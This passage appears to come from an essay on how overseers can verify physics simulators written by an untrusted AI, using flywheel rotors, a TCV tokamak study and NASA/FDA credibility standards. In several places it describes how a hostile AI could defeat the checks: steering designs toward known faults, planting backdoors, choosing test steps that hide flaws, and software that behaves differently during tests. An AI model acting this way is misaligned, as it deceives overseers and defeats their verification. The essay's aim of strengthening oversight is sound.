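Withholding outcomes works even if the AI that wrote the simulator is hostile. The AI does not have the 60 bursting speeds, so it can't fit a program to them or copy them into it. Unless it is lucky, it can pass only by writing a program that predicts bursting speeds. Getting through 59 cases without a miss supports a limit of 5 per cent on the miss rate, whatever the AI's intentions.

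A pass therefore shows real predictive ability within the tested range, but not that the AI uses this ability faithfully outside it. Even within that range, 60 random cases will usually miss a rare fault. Such a fault would seldom matter if someone else chose the designs, but an AI that knows where the fault is can propose a design that falls there. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, testing a model on sample inputs can fail to reveal a deliberately planted fault.

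### Whether independent simulators make independent mistakes

The overseers can ask another team or another AI for a second simulator and treat any disagreement between the two as a warning. This helps less the more often both simulators make the same mistake. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent mistakes would explain.

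*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. The researchers requested 69 programs, using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed a screening test of 200 random cases. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, while about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

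The researchers found this mistake by reading the code. The screening test had little chance of catching it, because a program that fails on 420 cases in a million passes 200 random cases about 92 per cent of the time. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting removed the mistakes that only one program made and left the one they shared.

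A second program helps least when the same AI writes it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30 per cent.

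Choosing a better AI may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When some models graded others, they overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Similarly, a simulator can approve a bad rotor if the AI that wrote the simulator made the same mistake as the AI that designed the rotor.

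Shared errors are especially misleading after a search. In the earlier example, the simulator overestimated the best of a million designs by 6.9 per cent on average, so the prediction of a second simulator with independent errors would typically differ by that much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models from different companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the two simulators' errors were equally large and had that correlation, the second would overestimate the chosen design by 0.77 × 6.9, or 5.3 per cent. The two predictions would differ by only 1.6 per cent, and the overseers might well take this as confirmation that the first was accurate.

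Adding more simulators might not help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models' estimates of unknown quantities. On one set of questions, averaging all 15 did not reduce their bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. All these figures come from forecasts, quiz questions and short programs, so the errors of two rotor simulators could be more or less correlated.

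A stress program that engineers wrote before the AI existed is a sensible second simulator, because the AI cannot have influenced it. But it may still lack a rule for peeling, so agreement between the simulators is much weaker evidence than disagreement.

The overseers can also deliberately look for disagreement. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) train rival models to agree with the original on its training data and disagree with it as much as possible on new cases. If the rivals disagree more on the new cases than on unseen cases from the same distribution as the training data, the training data do not determine the answers for the new cases. The method can detect a shift with as few as ten new cases.

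For the rotor, the overseers could ask another AI for a physically plausible simulator that matches the open rotors equally well but predicts the lowest possible bursting speed for the new design. Simulator B would be a good answer. Failure to find a simulator like B is reassuring only if the other AI was free to use different physics. Ginsberg and colleagues restrict their rival simulators to the same type of model as the original, so a mistake built into that type could go undetected.

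### Readable programs, ranges and freezing

If simulator A is a page of formulas, an engineer who knows carbon fibre can see that it has no rule for peeling. The engineer could not see the same omission by reading through the millions of adjustable numbers in a neural network. A short physical model is therefore often preferable, even if its average error is slightly higher. This only helps if the engineer reads the whole program and knows which rules it should contain, and one who had worked only with steel might find nothing wrong with simulator A.

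The original proposal recommends calculating over ranges of uncertain starting conditions, which can expose faults that appear only at exact values. Suppose a simulator overestimates the bursting speed only when the rim is exactly 12 millimetres thick. A calculation that covers every thickness from 11.8 to 12.2 millimetres will also include the correct, lower speeds.

But varying a simulator's inputs does not correct for a physical law it leaves out. If the strength along the fibres is uncertain by 5 per cent, simulator A predicts between about 29,200 and 30,700, far above the 21,200 at which the layers peel. The overseers should also choose the input ranges themselves and check that the program covers them fully. With 20 uncertain inputs, testing every combination of highest and lowest values takes more than a million runs, and the worst result may lie between those values.

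Freezing the simulator before anyone proposes a design stops the AI from adjusting it to favour a particular rotor. This works only if the AI does not already know what it will propose, which is doubtful when it does both jobs. The overseers can make such foreknowledge less likely by requesting a simulator for spinning machines in general and mentioning the carbon-fibre flywheel only after freezing the program. They should also hide the program from the designer, which could otherwise search it for faults. Even so, a copy of the AI that wrote the program could probably guess much of what it contains, and freezing does not correct a blind spot that both copies share.

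### Verifying a model from an untrusted source

Computer scientists have studied how someone with little data can check a model from someone they do not trust. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call the first party the verifier and the second the prover. Their models give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a rotor will survive a test. Let D be the distribution that produces the cases, and let L(h) be the probability that model h is wrong about a random case from D. Let L(H) be the lowest error that any model in some class H can achieve. The verifier wants a model that satisfies

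L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

where ε is a small margin. If the prover is honest, the verifier will very probably accept a model that meets this condition. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier will very probably not accept a model that fails it, however much computing power the prover has.

When the verifier knows that some model in the class is perfect, the check is a held-out test. The verifier needs a number of cases proportional to 1/ε², however complicated the model is, whereas learning a model from scratch takes more cases as the class becomes more complicated. Overseers with 60 rotors can therefore test a simulator even if 60 rotors would have been too few to build it.

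When no model is perfect, the verifier must also find out how good the best one is. A model with an error of 15 per cent could be excellent for its class or very poor. The prover can help by supplying evidence that is easy to check. Suppose the class contains every rule of the form "rotors burst above this speed and survive below it". The prover points out that in 12 per cent of all tests the rotor burst below 20,000 revolutions per minute, and in another 12 per cent it survived above 25,000. A rule with a cutoff of 20,000 or more is wrong about the first group, and a rule with a lower cutoff is wrong about the second. Every rule in the class is therefore wrong at least 12 per cent of the time, so one with an error of 13 per cent is nearly the best available. The verifier needs only enough random cases to check the sizes of the two groups.

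For rules with d separate cutoffs, this method needs roughly √d cases, while learning needs roughly d. The method guarantees an error of at most about twice the lowest possible. In another protocol, the verifier chooses many cases and asks the prover for the answers. The verifier already knows some of them, so it can catch a prover who lies. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes of rules, checking a model takes about as many cases as learning one.

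All these guarantees concern probabilities under D. If two models differ only on cases that D never produces, they have the same L(h), and no number of cases from D can distinguish them. Simulators A and B differ only in this way when D contains only metal rotors. A dishonest prover could submit A without having to defeat the protocol, because A satisfies the protocol's condition.

### Extensions to new kinds of cases

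Later work relaxes this limit but needs either outcomes of the new kind or further assumptions. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026), the builder can publish a model with a certificate that records the results of the learning program's queries to the data. Anyone can check the certificate against their own distribution, even if the builder used a different one. If the program made k queries, each depending on earlier results, the number of cases needed for the check grows with log k, while the number needed for learning grows roughly with √k. But the checker still needs cases from the new distribution, which for the rotor would mean bursting several made of carbon fibre.

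*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) presents a method that needs descriptions of the new cases but not their outcomes. The method compares the new descriptions with the old ones and either rejects the new cases or returns a model with a guaranteed error rate on them. Its simplest form assumes that one rule from a known class is correct for both old and new cases. Without that assumption, the guarantee depends on λ, the lowest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single rule can achieve. If the best rule is wrong for 1 per cent of metal rotors and 30 per cent of carbon-fibre ones, λ is 31 per cent. Klivans and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can avoid depending on λ, and nobody can measure λ without outcomes for the new cases.

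*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the model to decline to answer. The model then has a low error rate even on cases chosen by an adversary, which suits a situation where the AI picks the designs. The guarantee again requires the true rule to belong to a known class of limited complexity. The model may also decline to answer for every carbon-fibre rotor, which would at least warn the overseers that the record does not cover those rotors.

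A different approach uses two competing AIs as advisers. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) describes a referee that must choose the better of two models whose workings it cannot see, with help from two advisers, at least one of which is honest. In one version, the referee draws random cases, keeps those on which the models disagree, and asks both advisers for the true answers. If the advisers contradict each other, the referee measures one disputed case and trusts the adviser that was right about it.

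For simulators A and B, this would focus the effort on carbon-fibre rotors, where a single burst test could show that an answer is false. But the honest adviser has to know the true bursting speeds, and perhaps neither AI knows them for a new kind of rotor. The referee also learns only which simulator is better, and even the better one could be too inaccurate to justify building the rotor.

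## Extending trust beyond the record by small real trials

The overseers have no held-out cases for a carbon-fibre rotor, but they have three options besides trusting the simulator or abandoning the design. They can make the rotor more like those they have tested, run it well below its predicted bursting speed, or build a modest version and test it against a prediction written down beforehand, and these methods work best together.

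### Smaller departures and safety margins

In the earlier example, simulator A left out the stress that pulls the layers of a carbon-fibre rim apart, and simulator B included it. That stress grows with the square of the rim's thickness, so halving the thickness reduces it from 4 per cent of the stress around the rim to 1 per cent. At 30,000 revolutions per minute it would be 20 megapascals, half of what the material can withstand. Both simulators would then predict a burst at that speed. The thinner rotor would store only about half as much energy, but the overseers would no longer need to know which simulator is right about peeling.

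A safety margin can protect people from a fault that nobody has identified. The AI's rotor would run at 15,000, half the speed at which simulator A predicts a burst. If it burst at 21,200, as simulator B predicts, it would break the laboratory's rule but still survive normal operation. Margins reduce performance, because a flywheel's energy is proportional to the square of its speed. Running this one at 12,000 instead of 15,000 would reduce its energy by 36 per cent.

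The size of the margin is hard to decide. The overseers have 60 measured errors to guide them for metal rotors but none for carbon fibre. A margin in speed also gives less protection against failures that depend on something other than speed, such as the resin weakening with age.

A predict-first experiment supplies the missing measurement through a real trial of a new design, run after the team has written down its prediction of the outcome. Teams in blind comparisons also make predictions before the results are revealed, but in a predict-first experiment the result cannot leak because it doesn't exist yet.

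### The TCV study

A tokamak uses magnets to hold a ring of plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Operators end each run, or shot, by reducing the electric current that flows around the ring, a shutdown called a rampdown. The rampdown can itself make the plasma unstable (Chu, 2025, *New prediction model could improve the reliability of fusion power plants*). If the plasma collapses while it still holds a lot of energy, an event called a disruption, it can damage the machine's inner wall.

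In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to design safer shutdowns for TCV, a small research tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. The simulator combines equations for the plasma's energy and density with neural networks that estimate what physicists cannot easily calculate. For example, one network adjusts a formula for how long the plasma holds its heat, but by no more than 25 per cent. With this structure, the simulator needed less data.

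The team trained the simulator on 311 shutdowns and checked it on 131 others. It usually predicted the main quantities to within tens of per cent, though the worst 5 per cent of predictions could be far off. Nearly all these shutdowns were at low performance. Only five came from the high-performance regime that a power plant would need, with high plasma pressure and a density close to the limit, and all five were incomplete. The check therefore provided little evidence of how well the simulator would predict the shutdowns that the team wanted to design.

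A reinforcement-learning program then searched for good shutdowns in the simulator, which could run about 10,000 a second. The program chose how the current, the heating and the plasma's shape should change over time. Plans lost points for being slow and for approaching known limits. One of these was the density limit, above which a plasma with a given current tends to become unstable. A plan incurred a penalty if it had more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.8 times that limit, and a penalty 50 times larger if it had more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit itself. The smaller penalty provided a safety margin. The program varied the starting conditions and parts of the physics at random, so that a plan had to work under many assumptions.

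The team entered the resulting fixed schedule into the machine's control system by hand. Before this work, two shots with an ordinary schedule had started from 140 kiloamperes and disrupted at about 80. The new schedules were meant to reach 40.

The first optimised shot reached its target before the plasma disrupted, but an old software fault had made the plasma's shape deviate from the plan. The team used two more shots to fix that. The fourth shot disrupted when the plasma lost its vertical position. The plan would have been tolerable if the machine had followed it exactly, but a small error in the gap between the plasma and the inner wall made the vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The training environment had not included such errors.

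The 131 held-out shutdowns probably could not have exposed this weakness. Such a test gives the simulator the gap that the machine actually had, whereas a new plan has to work even when the real gap differs from the planned one. Wang and colleagues added random gap errors to the training environment and got a plan that narrowed the plasma less. A later shot had similar control errors without the surge in instability, even though its plasma was more elongated, which usually makes a plasma less stable.

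The team retrained the simulator and redesigned the shutdowns four times during the experiment. Each round took less than ten hours on a single processor, so they could do it between experiment days. On the last day, they recorded predictions for four shots, two at the baseline of 140 kiloamperes and two at 170, about 20 per cent higher. They had no shutdown data from high-performance shots at the higher current. All four shots ended safely below 40 kiloamperes.

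Both shots at the higher current shut down safely, but only one prediction was clearly successful. That shot mostly stayed within its predicted ranges. The other lost some of its heating power and began with an instability that the simulator did not include, so it strayed further from the prediction. Although it ended safely, it counts as a miss when deciding how far to trust the simulator.

Wang and colleagues urge caution about the statistics because the experiment had only nine shots, two of which were spent debugging the software fault. The optimised shots ended with significantly less energy than the five old ones. They also ended at a lower current, but that difference was significant only when the two debugging shots were excluded (p = 0.024, against 0.12 with them). Conditions in a tokamak, such as the state of its walls, also change from day to day. Both shutdowns at 170 kiloamperes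 were safe, but by the counting method used for the rotors, the failure rate at that current could still be as high as 78 per cent.

I think the study is better evidence for its method than for any particular shutdown plan. The failure on the fourth shot exposed a specific omission, and the corrected plan then handled the same kind of error. Researchers can also run trials mainly to enlarge the record. *Integrated modeling of dedicated ramp up experiments at TCV* describes shots that deliberately varied the current, shape, magnetic field and density, because earlier models of the start of a shot had relied on a limited set of cases.

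### What engineering standards require

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage to its heat-resistant tiles with a program called Crater, which its developers had calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers knew it usually overestimated damage, and they judged the shuttle safe to return. Columbia broke up on re-entry, and all seven people on board died. When investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a real panel from a wing's front edge, it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

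NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes the domain of validation, where a simulator has matched real measurements, from the domain of operation, where the real machine will operate. The domain of validation is much the same as the tested range. The standard, first issued after that accident, rates a simulator's validation from 0 to 4. Level 4 requires agreement with the real machine in its operating environment, with tests that span the whole domain of operation, while level 2 requires agreement only with a representative system. A simulator tested only on metal rotors could reach at most level 2 for the carbon-fibre rotor, and only if metal rotors count as representative.

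The standard rates each proposed use separately. A first use, or one very different from earlier uses, gets level 1 if the simulator's type and assumptions suit the task. NASA advises against combining the ratings, so a good score for careful programming can't make up for a lack of relevant tests. When someone uses a simulator beyond its limits, the report to decision-makers must include an explicit warning and at least a rough estimate of the effect.

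How much of the standard a project should follow depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how much other evidence supports the decision. The table shows the part of NASA's scheme that concerns injuries.

| Evidence for the decision | Minor injury possible | Severe injury possible | Death or permanent disability possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the simulator | Follow it in full | Follow it in full | Follow it in full |
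| Mostly the simulator, with ample tests of similar machines | Managers decide | Follow it in full | Follow it in full |
| The simulator, limited tests of the real machine and ample tests of similar ones | Managers decide | Managers decide | Follow it in full |
| Mainly tests of the real machine | No strong need | Managers decide | Managers decide |
| Ample tests of the real machine | No strong need | No strong need | Managers decide |

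Real trials therefore let the overseers demand less of the simulator, because the decision depends less on it. An enclosure also helps, since a rotor that bursts behind a thick wall is much less likely to hurt anyone. The scheme seems too lenient for simulators written by AI in one respect, because it lets credible results from another simulator move a decision from the first row to the second, just as ample tests of similar machines can. If the same AI wrote both simulators, they may share a mistake.

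*Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (V&V 40), a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), applies the same principle to medical devices. Under the 2018 edition, which is still current, the evidence for a model should match how heavily a decision relies on it and what would follow if the decision were wrong. A simulation that helps choose between two prototypes for a laboratory test needs less support than one that replaces the test.

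The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a similar approach to manufacturers who use simulations to support medical device applications. FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) covers models based on physics or known mechanisms. In an article of the same title, Lenz (2022) reported that when the agency released the draft, it complained that applications often failed to explain why anyone should believe the model for its intended purpose. The final guidance builds on ASME's standard and excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. The exclusion depends on the kind of model, so stress formulas written by an AI would presumably still qualify.

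In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance for AI models that support decisions about drugs. It proposes a seven-step assessment and again bases the required evidence on the model's influence and the consequences of error. NASA (2025) has also revised the handbook that accompanies its standard, adding guidance on AI models.

### A staged plan for the rotor

Suppose the AI proposes a carbon-fibre rim 100 millimetres thick. The team has only simulator A, and nobody has thought about peeling. The team makes six rotors of the same material and outside diameter, with rims from 50 to 100 millimetres thick in steps of 10. It plans to spin each one behind a thick wall until it bursts, starting with the thinnest. Simulator A predicts that all six will burst at 30,000 revolutions per minute.

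Each prediction needs a range. The team has no data on prediction errors for carbon fibre, so it uses the standard deviation of 3.6 per cent from the metal rotors. A range that should contain 99 per cent of results extends about 2.6 standard deviations either way, from 27,200 to 32,800. A 90 per cent range would reveal a faulty simulator sooner, but even a perfect simulator would have a 47 per cent chance of at least one miss in six stages (1 − 0.9⁶). With 99 per cent ranges, that chance is 6 per cent.

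Under the stop rule, if any rotor bursts outside its predicted range, the team spins no thicker rotor until it has explained the result. This includes a rotor that lasts longer than predicted, because that too means the simulator is wrong about something. These results are invented, but they follow simulator B's physics with some ordinary variation.

| Rim thickness | Predicted range | Burst at | Decision |
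|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 27,200–32,800 | 30,600 | Continue |
| 60 mm | 27,200–32,800 | 29,300 | Continue |
| 70 mm | 27,200–32,800 | 29,900 | Continue |
| 80 mm | 27,200–32,800 | 26,400 | Stop |
| 90 mm | 27,200–32,800 | Not tested | |
| 100 mm | 27,200–32,800 | Not tested | |

In rims thicker than about 71 millimetres, the layers separate before the fibres break. An 80-millimetre rotor should burst at about 26,500, but with ordinary variation there is nearly a one-in-four chance that it would burst inside the range and the problem would go unnoticed. The 90-millimetre rotor should burst at about 23,600, so testing it would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

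The miss obliges the team to do the following.

1. Keep the fragments and check the instruments. The team may discard the result only for a documented fault in the test rig.
2. Find the physical cause. Lowering every prediction by 12 per cent would match the 80-millimetre rotor, but it would give 26,400 for the 100-millimetre one, which would really burst at about 21,200.
3. Correct the simulator and rerun it on every rotor in the record, old and new, in case the correction has made other predictions worse.
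4. Predict the result for another 80-millimetre rotor and burst it. The rotor that exposed the fault helped to correct the simulator, so it can no longer count as a test.
5. Review any earlier decision that relied on the faulty version.

The corrected simulator predicts that the full-size rotor will burst at 21,200, far below the 27,000 that the laboratory requires, so the team can reject it without building it. According to the simulator, a rim about 79 millimetres thick would just meet the requirement. To keep the 10 per cent allowance for error, the team should choose a rim of 70 millimetres, and the team has already burst a rotor with a rim that thick.

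Counting successes can't justify a plan like this. Even if three rotors all fall inside their ranges, the miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. The plan depends instead on the simulator's error growing gradually from one stage to the next, so that a miss appears while it is still small. Errors don't always grow gradually. Wang and colleagues note that at JET, a much larger European tokamak, raising the current by about 15 per cent increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 per cent. The safest step may therefore be smaller than it looks on the drawing.

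The team also has to vary the right variable. If it had built only the 100-millimetre rotor and raised its speed gradually, the rotor might have stretched exactly as predicted at every step until the layers peeled apart at 21,200. The overseers should choose the steps themselves, with advice from someone who knows the material, because an AI could hide the fault by recommending steps in speed.

### Why simulation cannot replace the trials

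Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives a reason to doubt that a sufficiently powerful computer could make real trials unnecessary, even though the world follows physical laws. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the builders of a simulator have to decide what to leave out, and to do that well they need to know how rockets fail. For example, fuel can slosh around in a tank and push the rocket off course. Engineers who know about sloshing can include it in the simulator, but they can also design the rocket to prevent it. If they don't know about it, they will probably overlook it in both the simulator and the design, as the AI did with peeling.

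The essay also cites Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. In 2021, the company said its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Waymo could check its simulator against the real miles.

The argument is a little too strong as a general rule. A simulator built from basic equations can reveal a failure that its builders never listed. If simulator A had calculated the stresses in every direction, an engineer might have noticed the tension between the layers without having heard of peeling. Understanding AI itself mentions a robot hand, trained by OpenAI in simulation, that could then solve a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. Good simulators can greatly reduce the number of trials. But according to Wang and colleagues, aircraft engineers still mostly use models fitted to flight tests when they design controls and flight simulators, even though they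 have understood the equations of air flow for well over a century.

Real trials have another advantage when the overseers do not trust the AI. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that nature does not try to deceive experimenters. A carbon-fibre rim will burst at the same measured speed whoever wrote the simulator, provided that the AI doesn't control the sensors. Software inside the machine, however, can behave differently during a test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution properly only while they were running. If the AI also writes the flywheel's control program, good behaviour in the test pit is weaker evidence of how the flywheel will behave in service.

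### Where small steps do not work

Some designs have no small version that behaves like the full one. Future tokamaks should produce enough fusion for the plasma to heat itself substantially, which a machine the size of TCV cannot reproduce. The TCV team raised the current by 20 per cent within one machine. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, should eventually run at 15 million amperes, nearly 90 times the current in those last shots. Wang and colleagues expect operators to start such machines at low performance and improve in small steps, retraining the simulator as they go. That is sensible, but the first steps on a new machine will depend partly on experience from different ones. Engineers can test parts separately, but they may miss failures that arise where the parts meet.

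Harms that appear late are hard to detect because each stage has to last long enough to reveal them. If a rotor's resin takes two years to weaken, six stages in sequence take 12 years, and a team that spends a week on each won't see the resin weaken. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about 30 years before researchers reported in 1971 that it had caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters. For the flywheels, the overseers can keep one rotor running in an enclosure, always several thousand hours ahead of any rotor in service, and limit how many others they install until that one has aged. This works only if the enclosed rotor undergoes the same heat, loads and stops as the others.

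Small trials also reveal little about rare harms. Suppose the flywheel company tosses a coin after each mild vibration alarm to decide whether to rebalance the rotor, and the true failure rates are 2 per cent with rebalancing and 5 per cent without. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company needs about 590 alarms in each group. That is more than twice as many mild alarms as its whole log contains, and the company must then wait a year for the results.

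Staging fails when even the smallest step is irreversible. Biologists can alter an insect so that it passes a chosen gene to nearly all its offspring. In some versions, a few escaped insects could spread that gene through a wild population, and a stop rule would be useless after the escape. Understanding AI gives a military example: China cannot carry out practice invasions of Taiwan to collect data for a simulator. In such cases, the overseers can test components and run contained trials, but they can't test the event that matters most. If they still can't rule out an unacceptable harm, they should not take the first step just because it is small.
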